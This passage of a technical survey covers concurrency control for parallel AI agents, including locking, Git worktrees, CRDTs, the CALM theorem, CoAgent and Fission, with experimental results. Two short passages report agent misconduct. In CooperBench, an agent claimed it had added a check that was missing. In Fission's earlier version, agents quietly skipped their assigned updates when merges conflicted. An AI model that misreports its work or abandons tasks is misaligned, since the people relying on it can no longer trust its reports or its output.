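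This pattern suggests leaving the early searches unprotected and locking the data once the agent has done a lot of work. Suppose the agent in the six-minute task has read all 20 objects by the end of the first minute. If the system checks and locks them at that point, an attempt fails 28% of the time, but each failure wastes only one minute. Not counting any wait for the locks, the task takes 6.4 minutes on average instead of 44. But nobody else can change those 20 objects for the remaining five minutes.

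ATCC makes this decision with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good outcomes. The policy's inputs are how long the agent pauses between queries, how fast its read and write sets are growing, how often it has already had to retry, and whether many other agents are trying to use the same data. The policy can then leave the transaction without locks, lock only the contested data, or lock everything the transaction has used. Before locking an item the agent has already read, the system checks that the item has not changed. A transaction keeps its locks until it ends.

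Two further rules reduce the waiting and lost work that these locks cause. A transaction keeps its new values private until it commits, so others can still read the old ones without waiting. Each transaction also has a priority that rises with the work it has done, the time it has waited and the number of times it has failed. A transaction can take a lock from one with lower priority, which then has to start again. This protects transactions that have already done a lot of work, but an agent that has just begun can still lose everything it has done.

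In the flight-booking test, ATCC completed about 2.5 agent transactions a second, twice as many as a locking method and 2.5 times as many as Silo, a purely optimistic method. It used about 13,000 tokens per transaction, compared with 33,000 for Silo. The slowest transactions took around 70 seconds, versus 290 under locking.

Silo processed as many transactions overall as ATCC did, but most were short transactions from ordinary programs. Those programs could change a record and commit many times while an agent was still reasoning, so the agents kept failing. A database can therefore have good total throughput even when its agents rarely finish.

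ATCC's larger claims need some caution. Its reported speed-ups of up to four orders of magnitude come from comparisons with methods under which agents completed almost nothing. Against plain locking, ATCC was usually about twice as fast when many transactions competed for the same data. Most of the tests also simulated agents by pausing for only 1 to 20 milliseconds between operations, much less time than a real model takes to reason, though the flight-booking test used a real model.

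Rerunning an agent may also change what it reads. Even with the same request, less than half of the flight agent's plan was the same from one run to the next. Some older databases respond to a failed optimistic attempt by locking everything that attempt read and trying again. With an agent, the new attempt could easily use records that aren't locked, while the locks protect records it never uses.

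## Separate copies and merging

Coding agents that work in parallel usually each get their own copy of the code, as in the C compiler project. Nobody else can change an agent's copy while the agent reasons, so the agent never has to wait for a lock or retry a rejected write. Conflicts appear later, when the copies are merged.

### Branches, worktrees and merges

In Git, a branch is a series of commits that can grow independently of the main one, and a worktree is a directory that holds the files of one branch. The usual arrangement is as follows:

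1. Each agent gets a new branch, which starts from the latest commit on the main branch, and a worktree for it.
2. The agent edits, tests and commits its work there.
3. When it has finished, the agent, a manager agent or a person merges the branch into the main one.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls worktrees the safest default for concurrent changes. While a session is in a worktree, Claude Code blocks edits to the main working copy. The separation isn't complete, because all worktrees share the repository's `.git` directory. On most systems, if a user tells Claude Code in one worktree to stop asking about a command, that approval also applies in the others.

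A merge compares the text on two branches with the version in their common ancestor. *Merge-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models resolve merge conflicts, calls the ancestor's version base and the two branches' versions left and right. If only one branch changed a passage, Git takes the changed text. If both changed it differently, Git reports a conflict and leaves the choice to someone else.

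Merging separate copies works much like snapshot isolation, because the final check compares writes only with other writes. Git is more permissive in one way, since it compares passages and can combine two agents' changes to different parts of the same file, but it doesn't record what either agent read.

### A clean merge that breaks the program

Suppose `utils.py` defines a function `f_A`, and `report.py` calls it. Agent A writes a new file, `main.py`, that also calls `f_A`. Agent B, working on another branch, renames the function to `func_A`, searches for callers and updates the only one it finds, `report.py`.

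| File | Common ancestor | A's branch | B's branch | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `utils.py` | defines `f_A` | unchanged | defines `func_A` | defines `func_A` |
| `report.py` | calls `f_A` | unchanged | calls `func_A` | calls `func_A` |
| `main.py` | does not exist | calls `f_A` | does not exist | calls `f_A` |

The program works on each branch. Git merges the branches without a conflict because no file changed on both, but after the merge `main.py` calls a function that no longer exists.

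The handbook advises testing each branch before the merge and the combined code afterwards. Any test that runs `main.py` would catch this fault. A change of meaning is harder to detect. If B had kept the name but made the function return cents instead of dollars, the program would run, and only a test that checked an amount would fail. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) ranks the checks from weakest to strongest: the text merges, the program builds, the tests pass, and the program meets its specification. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the next.

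### How often branches conflict

Subramanian and colleagues also studied pull requests (proposals to merge a branch) that AI agents wrote on GitHub. Of 577,045 pairs that were open at the same time, only 7.4% changed any file in common. The researchers then replayed 5,936 merges of pairs that had changed the same source files, and 21.1% produced a textual conflict.

Such conflicts can occur even when agents edit different files. In a separate sample, 79 of 167 conflicts were between pull requests that changed no files in common. This can happen when branches start at different times. Suppose A's branch starts on Monday, somebody changes `config.py` on the main branch on Tuesday, and B's branch starts on Wednesday. A edits `config.py`, but B doesn't. B's branch contains Tuesday's change, so compared with Monday's version, both branches have changed the file. Subramanian and colleagues managed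 to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly.

An agent can therefore avoid some conflicts by updating its branch before the merge. Checking a pair for textual conflicts took a median of 0.02 seconds, so a system can check every pair while the agents are still working.

Many conflicts are also easy to resolve. In a pilot study of 162 conflicts, keeping the later pull request's text matched the project's eventual resolution for about half of the conflicting passages. Choosing correctly each time among the earlier text, the later text and both would have matched it for 76.2% of passages. The rest needed new text.

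### CAID

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built CAID, a system based on branches and merges. A manager agent works out which parts of the code depend on which, and assigns a part only after everything it depends on is in the main branch. Files that depend on each other go to the same "engineer" agent. Each engineer has its own worktree and must test its work before submitting it. If the merge fails, that engineer pulls the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again.

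To test whether the worktrees mattered, Geng and Neubig also ran a team in one shared directory, where the manager assigned separate files and told the engineers not to interfere with each other. These are the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | One agent | Team in a shared directory | Team in separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

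Yang and colleagues cite the PaperBench result as evidence that concurrency control affects how well agents perform. It is better evidence than their reinterpretation of old failures, because the two teams were meant to differ only in whether their agents worked in isolation. But the team in the shared directory had no locks or version checks, so the experiment shows only that worktrees worked better than instructions. On Commit0-Lite, CAID had half of its lead over a single agent even without worktrees.

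The advantage may also be unreliable. In the later comparison by Liu and colleagues, worktrees did no better than instructions on Commit0-Lite. Results can vary widely with how the manager divides the work. Two CAID runs on the library `minitorch` passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, and only the manager in the better run assigned a file that much of the rest depended on. If the benchmark score is an average over its 16 repositories, that difference alone would move it by 1.6 points, about half the gap between worktrees and instructions.

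CAID did not save time either. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers using Sonnet took more than twice as long as one agent and cost about four times as much. The engineers worked in parallel, but their changes had to be merged and tested one at a time. Raising the number of engineers from two to four improved the score, but eight scored lower than four.

### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to coordinate without a manager. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents work in separate containers and can message each other, but neither can see the other's code. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

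Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. According to a later abstract published by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, the best models often failed together even when each could build its own feature alone. In a small test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

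Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. Pairs that discussed a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents agreed on the lines but never discussed the parameter values their code had to share, so the program failed after the merge.

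Every pair in CooperBench worked in isolation, so the benchmark does not measure the effect of isolation. The single agent had no partner to coordinate with, but it also knew the requirements for both features. The tasks are also deliberately difficult to combine, and even the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of them. The agents never saw the merged program, so they could not repair it as CAID's engineers could. The low success rate therefore applies specifically to agents that exchange messages and then merge once, without any chance to fix the result.

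Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents lack social intelligence. Being unable to see each other's code probably made this worse. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it was done. The check was missing, but the agent's partner couldn't find out because it had no access to the branch. CooperBench now has an optional shared Git repository, through which agents can exchange code while they work. Newer models may also do better.

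### Data that always merges

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies can always merge automatically. Every copy accepts changes immediately, and copies that have received the same changes end up identical. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain that this depends on three properties of the merge:

- **Commutative:** merge(*x*, *y*) = merge(*y*, *x*), so it doesn't matter which copy arrives first.
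- **Associative:** merge(merge(*x*, *y*), *z*) = merge(*x*, merge(*y*, *z*)), so it doesn't matter which copies merge first.
- **Idempotent:** merge(*x*, *x*) = *x*, so receiving the same copy twice does no harm.

These properties do not guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the two agents in the refund example each have a copy of the account, and the merge keeps the larger balance. This rule has all three properties, but the balance is 150 in A's copy and 80 in B's, so the merged balance is 150 and the fee is lost.

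A better design calculates the balance instead of storing it. Each agent keeps a running total of what it has added and another of what it has deducted, and never changes the other agent's totals. The merge takes the larger value of each total, and the balance is 100 plus all additions minus all deductions.

| | Added by A | Deducted by B | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's copy | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| B's copy | 0 | 20 | 80 |
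| After merging | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| After merging with A's copy again | 50 | 20 | 130 |

This works because the totals never fall, so the larger value is always the newer one. It also lets an agent safely resend a copy after a timeout, which wouldn't be safe with the instruction "add 50".

Even this design cannot prevent an overdraft. If two agents each see a balance of 100 and each deduct 80, their copies will merge correctly and both show a balance of −60.

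Text CRDTs let several agents type in one document and put their insertions in the same order in every copy. But Cho and Lee (2026) point out in *AgentRoom* that if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, both versions survive and the program no longer compiles. *S-Bus* therefore recommends CRDTs for information that accumulates, and version checks for statements that can't both be true, such as two different figures for the same share of a portfolio. A CRDT can also hold a single value by keeping only the latest write, which makes all copies agree but loses the other agent's update.

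### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested a shared text CRDT with agents that wrote small web applications. One agent wrote an outline with TODO placeholders, and up to five others filled them in while watching each other's edits. The study compared parallel and sequential work in 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 50 parallel and 50 sequential runs per application.

| Application | Sequential | Parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
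|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Parallel work was 13.1% slower overall. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to the extra code the parallel agents wrote, noting that they took less time per character in five of the six applications. But a user who asked for a timer still had to wait longer for it, and nobody established that the extra code was useful. A language model rated the parallel programs 25% higher for performance and 7.7% lower for code quality.

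Every run ended with identical copies, but some programs contained duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Based on an inspection of 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had such semantic conflicts. The same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average 5–10%, so the true rate is unclear.

The method for claiming placeholders can also let two agents start the same task. An agent writes its name next to a TODO, waits 50 milliseconds, reads the entry again and starts work if its name is still there. But Pugachev reports that updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in twenty took more than 200. An agent could therefore check too early, see its own name and begin a task that another agent had won. The copies would soon agree on the winner, but both agents would already be working.

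Cho and Lee gave this job to a server, which refuses a claim on a file if another agent already holds it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a financial ledger under several conditions, and the same model graded the programs from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies, newer file wins | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents, shared CRDT | 11 | 0.575 |
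| Two agents, shared CRDT, instructions to collaborate | 7 | 0.588 |
| Two agents, shared CRDT, instructions, claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

The lowest score is weak evidence about Git branches, because when both agents had written a file with the same name, the system kept the newer one whole, while Git would have reported a conflict. The CRDT alone did only slightly better than a single agent. The largest improvement came with the claims and messages, but with so few runs, it could be due to chance.

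### When agents need no coordination

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies the tasks that agents can do on separate copies without coordinating. A program is monotonic if additional input never makes it withdraw a conclusion. In symbols, if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*). According to the theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, where "consistent" means that the outcome does not depend on the order in which information arrives.

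Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate this with deadlocks across several machines. Each machine has information about only some of the waiting relationships, but it can declare a deadlock as soon as it finds a cycle, because further relationships cannot remove that cycle. Deleting unused data, by contrast, requires checking with every machine, because an object with no references on one machine may still have a reference on another. Agent A in the canary deployment faced the same problem when it concluded that only three deployments were faulty.

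Suppose several agents research suppliers, and each adds its findings to its own copy of a log without changing existing entries. The system can merge the copies by keeping every entry. Once an entry shows that a supplier delivered an order within a week, later entries cannot change that fact. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) uses CALM to explain why travel-planning agents in one experiment could share an append-only notebook without locks.

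Some uses of the log are still unsafe. An agent that concludes "no supplier has failed an inspection" may have to withdraw that conclusion when the next entry arrives. Agents also have to coordinate when numbering entries, or two of them may both write entry 12.

Suppose the agents maintain a summary instead, and each can replace the sentence that names the cheapest supplier. The final text depends on which agent saves last, and an agent may already have placed an order based on a sentence that has since changed. The agents need a lock, a version check or a single writer.

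Some designs remove the need for coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a shopping cart that stores additions and deletions as two growing sets, so its copies can merge in any order. Checkout is still a problem, because an addition that arrives late would be left out of the order. One solution is to send the server a list of all the changes the order should include, so that it can wait for exactly those. Similarly, an agent could add a "summary of these 40 entries" to the log, which would still be correct after a 41st entry was added.

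The original proof covered only certain database queries. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable results, which include most work given to agents. In this version, coordination is necessary when a system must permanently rule out a result that was still possible. Choosing which of two agents gets a task rules out a result in this way, so a CRDT alone cannot make CodeCRDT's task claims safe.

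*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) tested the idea on ten business tasks with three models. Agents without coordination saw only their own part of a task, and the system joined their outputs. On the four monotonic tasks, such as writing a security audit, 90–100% of results were valid. On four tasks that involved a shared budget or limited capacity, no results were valid. Coordination fixed most of these failures but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens.

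The complete failure is not surprising, since agents that don't know about each other's requests can hardly stay within a shared budget. Dividing the budget in advance would avoid the problem. In the account example, if each agent may deduct at most 50 from the 100, they cannot overdraw the account, even if they never communicate. But one agent may then have to refuse a payment while the other has money left.

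### What agents cannot copy

A worktree copies only files. The software developer Adron Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that branches don't isolate a shared test database or cloud account. Two agents with separate worktrees can still run their tests on one database, and one agent may delete records that the other's test needs. Hall recommends giving each agent its own database, network ports and credentials, or allowing only one agent at a time to write to anything they must share.

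A live cluster is harder to copy for each agent than code is. Agents can edit separate copies of the files that describe a Kubernetes deployment and merge them like other code. They can also rehearse a repair on a test cluster, but a test cluster does not carry the real traffic, and it stops matching the live cluster as soon as the live one changes. To end an incident, an agent has to act on the live cluster, where other agents may also be working.

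Agents cannot copy an airline's booking system or a payment provider. They can prepare requests separately, but if two agents try to book the last seat, the airline must refuse one of them. An agent can draft an email on a branch, but once it has sent the email, a merge cannot change what the recipient has read.

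## Notifying agents so that they repair their own work

On a live system that agents cannot copy, locks make them wait and version checks make them repeat finished reasoning. In CoAgent, which Lyu, Zhang and colleagues presented in June 2026, the software around the agents instead notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has already read. The notification includes the new value, and the agent that receives it decides which parts of its work to redo.

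Lyu, Zhang and colleagues argue that databases block or abort transactions because an ordinary program can't judge whether a change matters to it. An agent often can, so an agent that has read a log file can ignore a line that another agent adds later. In the canary deployment, agent B copied a faulty image from `geo` before agent A repaired `geo`. Only the canary's image depended on the old value, so B could correct the image and keep the rest of its work.

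Databases have long been able to do something similar. *Transaction Repair* (Veldhuizen, 2014) describes a system that runs each transaction in its own branch of the database and repairs conflicts instead of restarting. *Repairing Conflicts among MVCC Transactions* (Dashti, John and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two money transfers that both pay a fee into one central account. If they conflict there, the paper's system reruns only the line that updates the fee account. But it needs information in advance about which lines depend on which reads, either from a programmer's annotations or from analysis of the code. Nobody annotates an agent's plan, so the model has to work out the dependencies when the change arrives.

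### Why notifying everyone can loop forever

In the earlier example, *x* and *y* both start at 8, agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B must set *y* to half of *x*. Suppose the software tells each agent about every change the other makes.

| Event | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read 8 and write half of it | 4 | 4 |
| Each learns of the other's write and corrects its own | 2 | 2 |
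| Each learns of the correction and corrects again | 1 | 1 |
| The same happens again | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each agent's correction fits the latest value but makes the other agent's value wrong, so they keep correcting without finishing, which is called a livelock. If the agents had taken turns, they would have finished after two writes.

*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) reports a similar loop in program repair. In most of its test programs, a step had to happen exactly once, and either of two modules could perform it. In one run, two agents kept adding or removing the same step at the same time, and the number of failed checks fell from 21 to 5 and stayed there. Merging every edit solved none of the 11 runs in which the agents' first edits conflicted. A coordinator that tested the edits separately and chose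 which to combine solved all 11. A single agent also solved all 11 and was much cheaper to run on these small programs.

CoAgent avoids the loop by giving every agent a place in a fixed order at launch and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose A comes before B. A sets *x* to 4 and gets no notification of B's write. B, which has already set *y* to 4, gets a notification that *x* is now 4 and changes *y* to 2. The result is the same as if A had finished before B started. The first agent never receives a notification, so it never has to revise its work. Once it finishes, it can no longer cause the second agent to revise, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent in turn.

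### Reads, late writes and notifications

For each object, CoAgent keeps a history of writes, sorted by the agents' places in the order instead of by time. The protocol's three rules are meant to make the live object match this history once all the agents have finished.

Under the first rule, an agent reads a value that includes its own writes and those of earlier agents, but not those of later agents. If a later agent has already changed a file, the software serves a saved copy from before that change. It can't copy a list of running programs, so it saves the output of the listing command after every write. Neither method works for an arbitrary database query. In that case, the software undoes the later agents' writes, runs the query, and notifies those agents so that they can decide whether to write again. Even a correct reading may not be final, because an earlier agent could still change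 the object, but the reader carries on without waiting.

The second rule covers late writes. Writes take effect immediately, so an agent that comes later in the order may write to an object before an earlier agent does. Suppose an account holds 100, A has to add 50, and B, which comes after A, has to deduct a 10% fee. The balance should end at 135. If B deducts the fee first, the balance falls to 90. When A's credit arrives, the software reverses the fee, adds the 50 and deducts the fee again, which gives 135 instead of 140. If B had set the balance to a fixed amount instead, the software would add A's write to the history and leave the live balance unchanged. An action that no tool can reverse, such as a payment, must wait until every earlier agent has committed.

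Under the third rule, an agent that has read a value receives a notification if an earlier agent then changes it. The notification contains the new value and arrives before the notified agent's next round of reasoning. That agent may then keep, change or withdraw its work, and may have to resume even if it had finished.

To apply these rules, the software needs information about what each tool call reads and writes, which it cannot determine from an arbitrary command. CoAgent's working agents therefore use only registered tools. They request new ones from another agent, the ToolSmith, which may read the live system but not change it. The ToolSmith declares what each new tool reads and writes and, where possible, adds a procedure for undoing its effects.

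The ToolSmith started with no tools and built 25 over 71 incidents from AIOpsLab. Half of the tools existed after the first 13 incidents. Agents with these tools resolved 63 incidents, while an agent with an unrestricted command line resolved 45, and the agents with the tools took 20% less time. The tools seem to have helped by showing the agents what to check. This comparison did not test how well CoAgent handles conflicts.

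### What the proof assumes

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues sketch a proof that the protocol gives a serializable result, under three assumptions about the agents:

1. An agent that runs alone from a suitable starting state completes its task.
2. An agent acts only through registered tools, which read and write only what they declare, and it takes in every notification before it acts again.
3. An agent that receives a notification correctly judges whether its plan depends on the change, and redoes exactly the work that did.

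The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one in which every read and write happens at its agent's place in the order, and every read returns the final correct value. The writes in the two runs match because the software puts late writes in their correct place in the order. The reads match because, by the third assumption, an agent that repairs its work correctly ends up as if it had read the new value from the start. In the imaginary run, every arrow in the dependency graph points from an earlier agent to a later one, so the graph has no cycle.

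The software enforces the order of writes whatever the model does, but nothing enforces the third assumption. The second assumption depends partly on a model too, because the ToolSmith decides what each tool declares. If it doesn't list a file that a tool reads, the software won't notify the agents that used the tool when that file changes.

The guarantee also applies only when every agent has finished and no notifications are outstanding. Until then, the live system may contain values that the software or an agent will later correct. A customer or a monitoring program could act on these values, since neither is part of the protocol.

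### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

The main experiment used five office tasks from WorkBench, a simulated workplace, and five incidents from AIOpsLab. None of these tasks was designed to conflict with another, so the researchers paired each with a task they wrote for a second agent. They ran every pair ten times under each of five protocols, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. A run counted as correct if its final state satisfied handwritten rules describing the result of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

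| Protocol | Correctness | Speed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | reference | 1× | 1× |
| Both at once, no coordination | much lower | about 1.5× | about 1× |
| Two-phase locking | much better than no coordination | 1.04× | considerably more |
| Optimistic control | much better than no coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | about 5% below the reference | 1.4× | about 1× |

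Even without coordination, two agents working at once were not twice as fast as one, because one task usually took longer than the other. CoAgent kept most of the possible speedup. With locking, deadlocks and restarts eliminated the speedup, and optimistic concurrency control restarted agents so often that it was slower than running them one after the other.

The canary deployment was one of the ten pairs, and the paper gives timings for one run under each protocol:

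| Protocol | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | faulty |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | correct |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | correct |

Under locking, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system stopped B, which waited about 21 seconds in all and then redid its whole task. Under optimistic control, B began by reading the whole application's state, so all three of A's repairs conflicted with that read. B had to start again and lost about 32 seconds of work.

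Under CoAgent, A came first in the order. Its repair of `geo` took effect at 15.7 seconds, and the software notified B. B reread the image, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's write, compared with about 29 seconds for starting again under optimistic control. The run used 1.2 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn. If B had come first, A would have received the notification instead, because the new canary belonged in the list of deployments A had read.

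In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, and it may vary between kinds of task. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models or further training to reduce these errors.

Every trial had only two agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well the protocol works with a long order, in which one agent may receive notifications from many others. The comparison also used a strict optimistic method that made a rejected agent start from scratch. Nobody has compared CoAgent with a method that lets a rejected agent revise its draft, such as STORM by Liu and colleagues.

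### Keeping finished work in Fission

The database company Chroma also wanted to avoid discarding reasoning, but it gave up a different guarantee. In its product Foundation, many agents build a shared wiki from company data and the logs of coding agents. Each agent gets a batch of material, searches for relevant pages, and reads and updates them, which can take several minutes. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, which is Chroma's own account of its product, describes the underlying protocol, Fission.

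Fission starts from a locking method called wound-wait:

1. Every batch has a timestamp from when it arrived.
2. An agent takes an exclusive lock on a page when it first reads it. Seeing the page in search results doesn't count as reading it.
3. If an older batch holds the page, the agent waits.
4. If a younger batch holds the page, the agent takes the lock, and the younger batch has to stop and try again.

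Batches cannot deadlock because only younger ones wait for older ones. An interrupted batch keeps its original timestamp, so it eventually becomes the oldest, and then no other batch can interrupt it.

Fission leaves an interrupted batch's writes in place, whereas a database would undo them. The agent releases its locks and later processes the batch again, starting from a wiki that already contains some of its edits. Escriva reasons that a correct fact on one page is still correct if the agent has to stop before it reaches the next. In one case, an agent found on its second attempt that a page already contained an incident report it was about to add.

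Users can no longer count on a batch appearing either completely or not at all. Suppose a batch reports that the payments service has moved to a new database, and an agent updates the payments page but has to stop before it reaches the backups page. Until the retry succeeds, the two pages disagree, and anyone who reads them may act on the wrong one. Other agents can also build on the half-finished update. If the retrying agent doesn't notice an edit it has already made, it may add the same fact twice.

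This is probably acceptable for a wiki, where a missing link or a repeated paragraph does little harm. It would be unacceptable for a transfer between two accounts, because stopping halfway would leave the money missing from both. Fission reduces the risk by giving agents a to-do list, which encourages them to write in an order that makes sense at every stage, such as adding a page's content before linking to it. Escriva says the resulting anomalies all appear benign, but doesn't report how often they occur.

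The figures Escriva does give are hard to interpret. About 39.7% of the batches that had to stop while waiting to read a page returned to the disputed page on the retry. When batches had to stop while waiting to write, 28.2% of the edits in their retries shared a beginning or an end with the disputed page. These figures suggest that agents often return to the same work, but they don't show whether the agents complete it correctly.

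An earlier version used Git to resolve conflicts, and agents unexpectedly gave up on their updates when their writes were rejected. This happened in seven of the eight calls that Escriva describes. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." In the eighth call, the agent correctly concluded that its update was unnecessary. An agent that is free to decide how to handle a conflict may abandon the task.

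### Model judgement and enforced checks

Storage that checks versions refuses every outdated write, whichever model sent it. But a model's judgement has an error rate, which may change with the model, the prompt or the length of the context. If an agent misjudges one important notification in twenty, and the mistakes are independent, it will judge all ten such notifications in a run correctly only about 60% of the time.

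The 5% rate may also be optimistic for harder cases. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as main agents that kept working while subagents sent them results. Some results overturned earlier work, while others were outdated, repeated or incomplete. The agent had to revise only the work a result affected and repeat the necessary checks. Scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1 out of 100, with Claude Sonnet 5 the highest. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the same family as the model in CoAgent's experiment, scored 30.6. For three of the models, the researchers also ran a reference program with access to the right response, and it scored over 96 each time.

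The average score was lowest, at 8.6, when a subagent sent a result the main agent already had. Fission depends on a similar skill, since a retrying agent has to recognise work that is already in the wiki. But the scores understate the models' judgement, because an agent that ended its run before the result arrived scored zero. The task was also harder than CoAgent's, where notifications include the name of the changed object and its new value. In Async-RBench, a subagent's report may make earlier work invalid without any explicit statement of this.

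Telling agents to rebuild their whole remaining plan after every result raised the scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Zeng and colleagues did not check whether the agents followed the instruction, so the gain could be small because the agents ignored it or because they rebuilt their plans badly.

Agents make similar mistakes when users cause the change. In *SWE-Touch* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2026), simulated users edited code while an agent was working on it. Agents sometimes kept edits that conflicted with the task, or replaced them without properly inspecting the repository again. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on websites and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions after the user changed the request.

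Yang and colleagues object that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. This objection applies only partly to CoAgent, because its software controls the order of writes and tracks which notifications it sent. An engineer could find out that B had received the new image and ignored it, but would have no reliable way to stop that from happening again.

Checks in ordinary code can take over some of the judgement. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents ATR, which records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks them before the action takes effect. Suppose an agent wants to refund £80 under a limit of £100, then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the refund, ATR blocks it. A plain version check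 would treat all three changes as conflicts.

ATR gave the right answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated only 15 cases and involved no language model. The developers wrote both the conditions and the expected answers, so the test shows that the code works but not that anyone can list the right conditions for a real task. When the researchers removed the link to an essential condition in 10% of unsafe cases, ATR allowed the action in 9.97% of all unsafe cases.

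An enforced check can therefore fail too, but a missing condition lets the same mistake through every time, and a developer who finds the gap can fix it permanently. The check must also cover every system the action depends on. In another ATR test, the refund limit changed after the conditions had passed but before the refund took effect. A final check on the order alone allowed all 100 refunds, while one that also included the version of the refund policy refused all 100.

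Mraz, Şerban and colleagues argue in *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) that guarantees must come from deterministic software, because a model may be wrong. In the easiest of their four coding tasks, agents repaired earlier faults without coordination, but the instructions already listed the important dependencies. In another task, which removed an outdated argument from Django, running agents in parallel broke the program. The planner then saw what had failed and scheduled the conflicting steps one after another. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running every step in sequence.

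Mraz and colleagues would still let agents repair conflicts, but the software would accept a repair only if the result satisfied the application's rules. In the canary deployment, a rule that no deployment may use the faulty image would catch an agent that ignored its notification. Somebody has to write that rule, and for a wiki page or a report there may be no rule that code can test.

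## Actions that cannot be rolled back

An agent that has to redo its work may already have charged a card or sent an email. In CoAgent, a tool comes with a registered procedure for undoing its effects only if one exists.

A database can abort a transaction because it controls everything the transaction has changed. It keeps the old values in a log, hides the new ones from other transactions, and restores the old ones if the transaction fails. It can't undo a reservation that an agent makes with an airline, because the airline's booking system commits the reservation in its own database as soon as the request arrives. Restoring a saved copy of the agent leaves the reservation in place and removes the agent's record of it.

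### Compensation and sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop transactions that last for hours or days from blocking everyone else. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, each of which commits and releases its locks at once. They called the series a saga. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ, a later action that reverses its effect. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

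*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

In the second sequence, the saga stops after *j* steps and the system reverses those steps, starting with the latest.

A compensation reverses the effect of an earlier action without restoring the old data. Suppose a hotel has ten free rooms and an agent reserves one, leaving nine. Another guest takes a room, leaving eight. To cancel the agent's reservation, the compensation must add one room to the current count, which gives nine. If it wrote back the original ten, it would erase the other guest's booking.

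Suppose a trip agent has to book a hotel and a flight, then email the itinerary. The hotel has one room left, and a second agent is looking for a room for another traveller.

| Time | Trip agent | Second agent | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | reserves the last room | | full |
| 40 s | | finds the hotel full and books a dearer one | full |
| 70 s | tries to book the flight and fails | | full |
| 75 s | cancels the room | | one room free |

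The saga's guarantee held: the trip agent was not left with a hotel but no flight, and it never sent the itinerary. But the other traveller is paying for a more expensive hotel because of a reservation that no longer exists. This could not have happened if the agents had taken turns, because either the trip agent would have released the room before the second agent looked, or the second agent would have booked it first.

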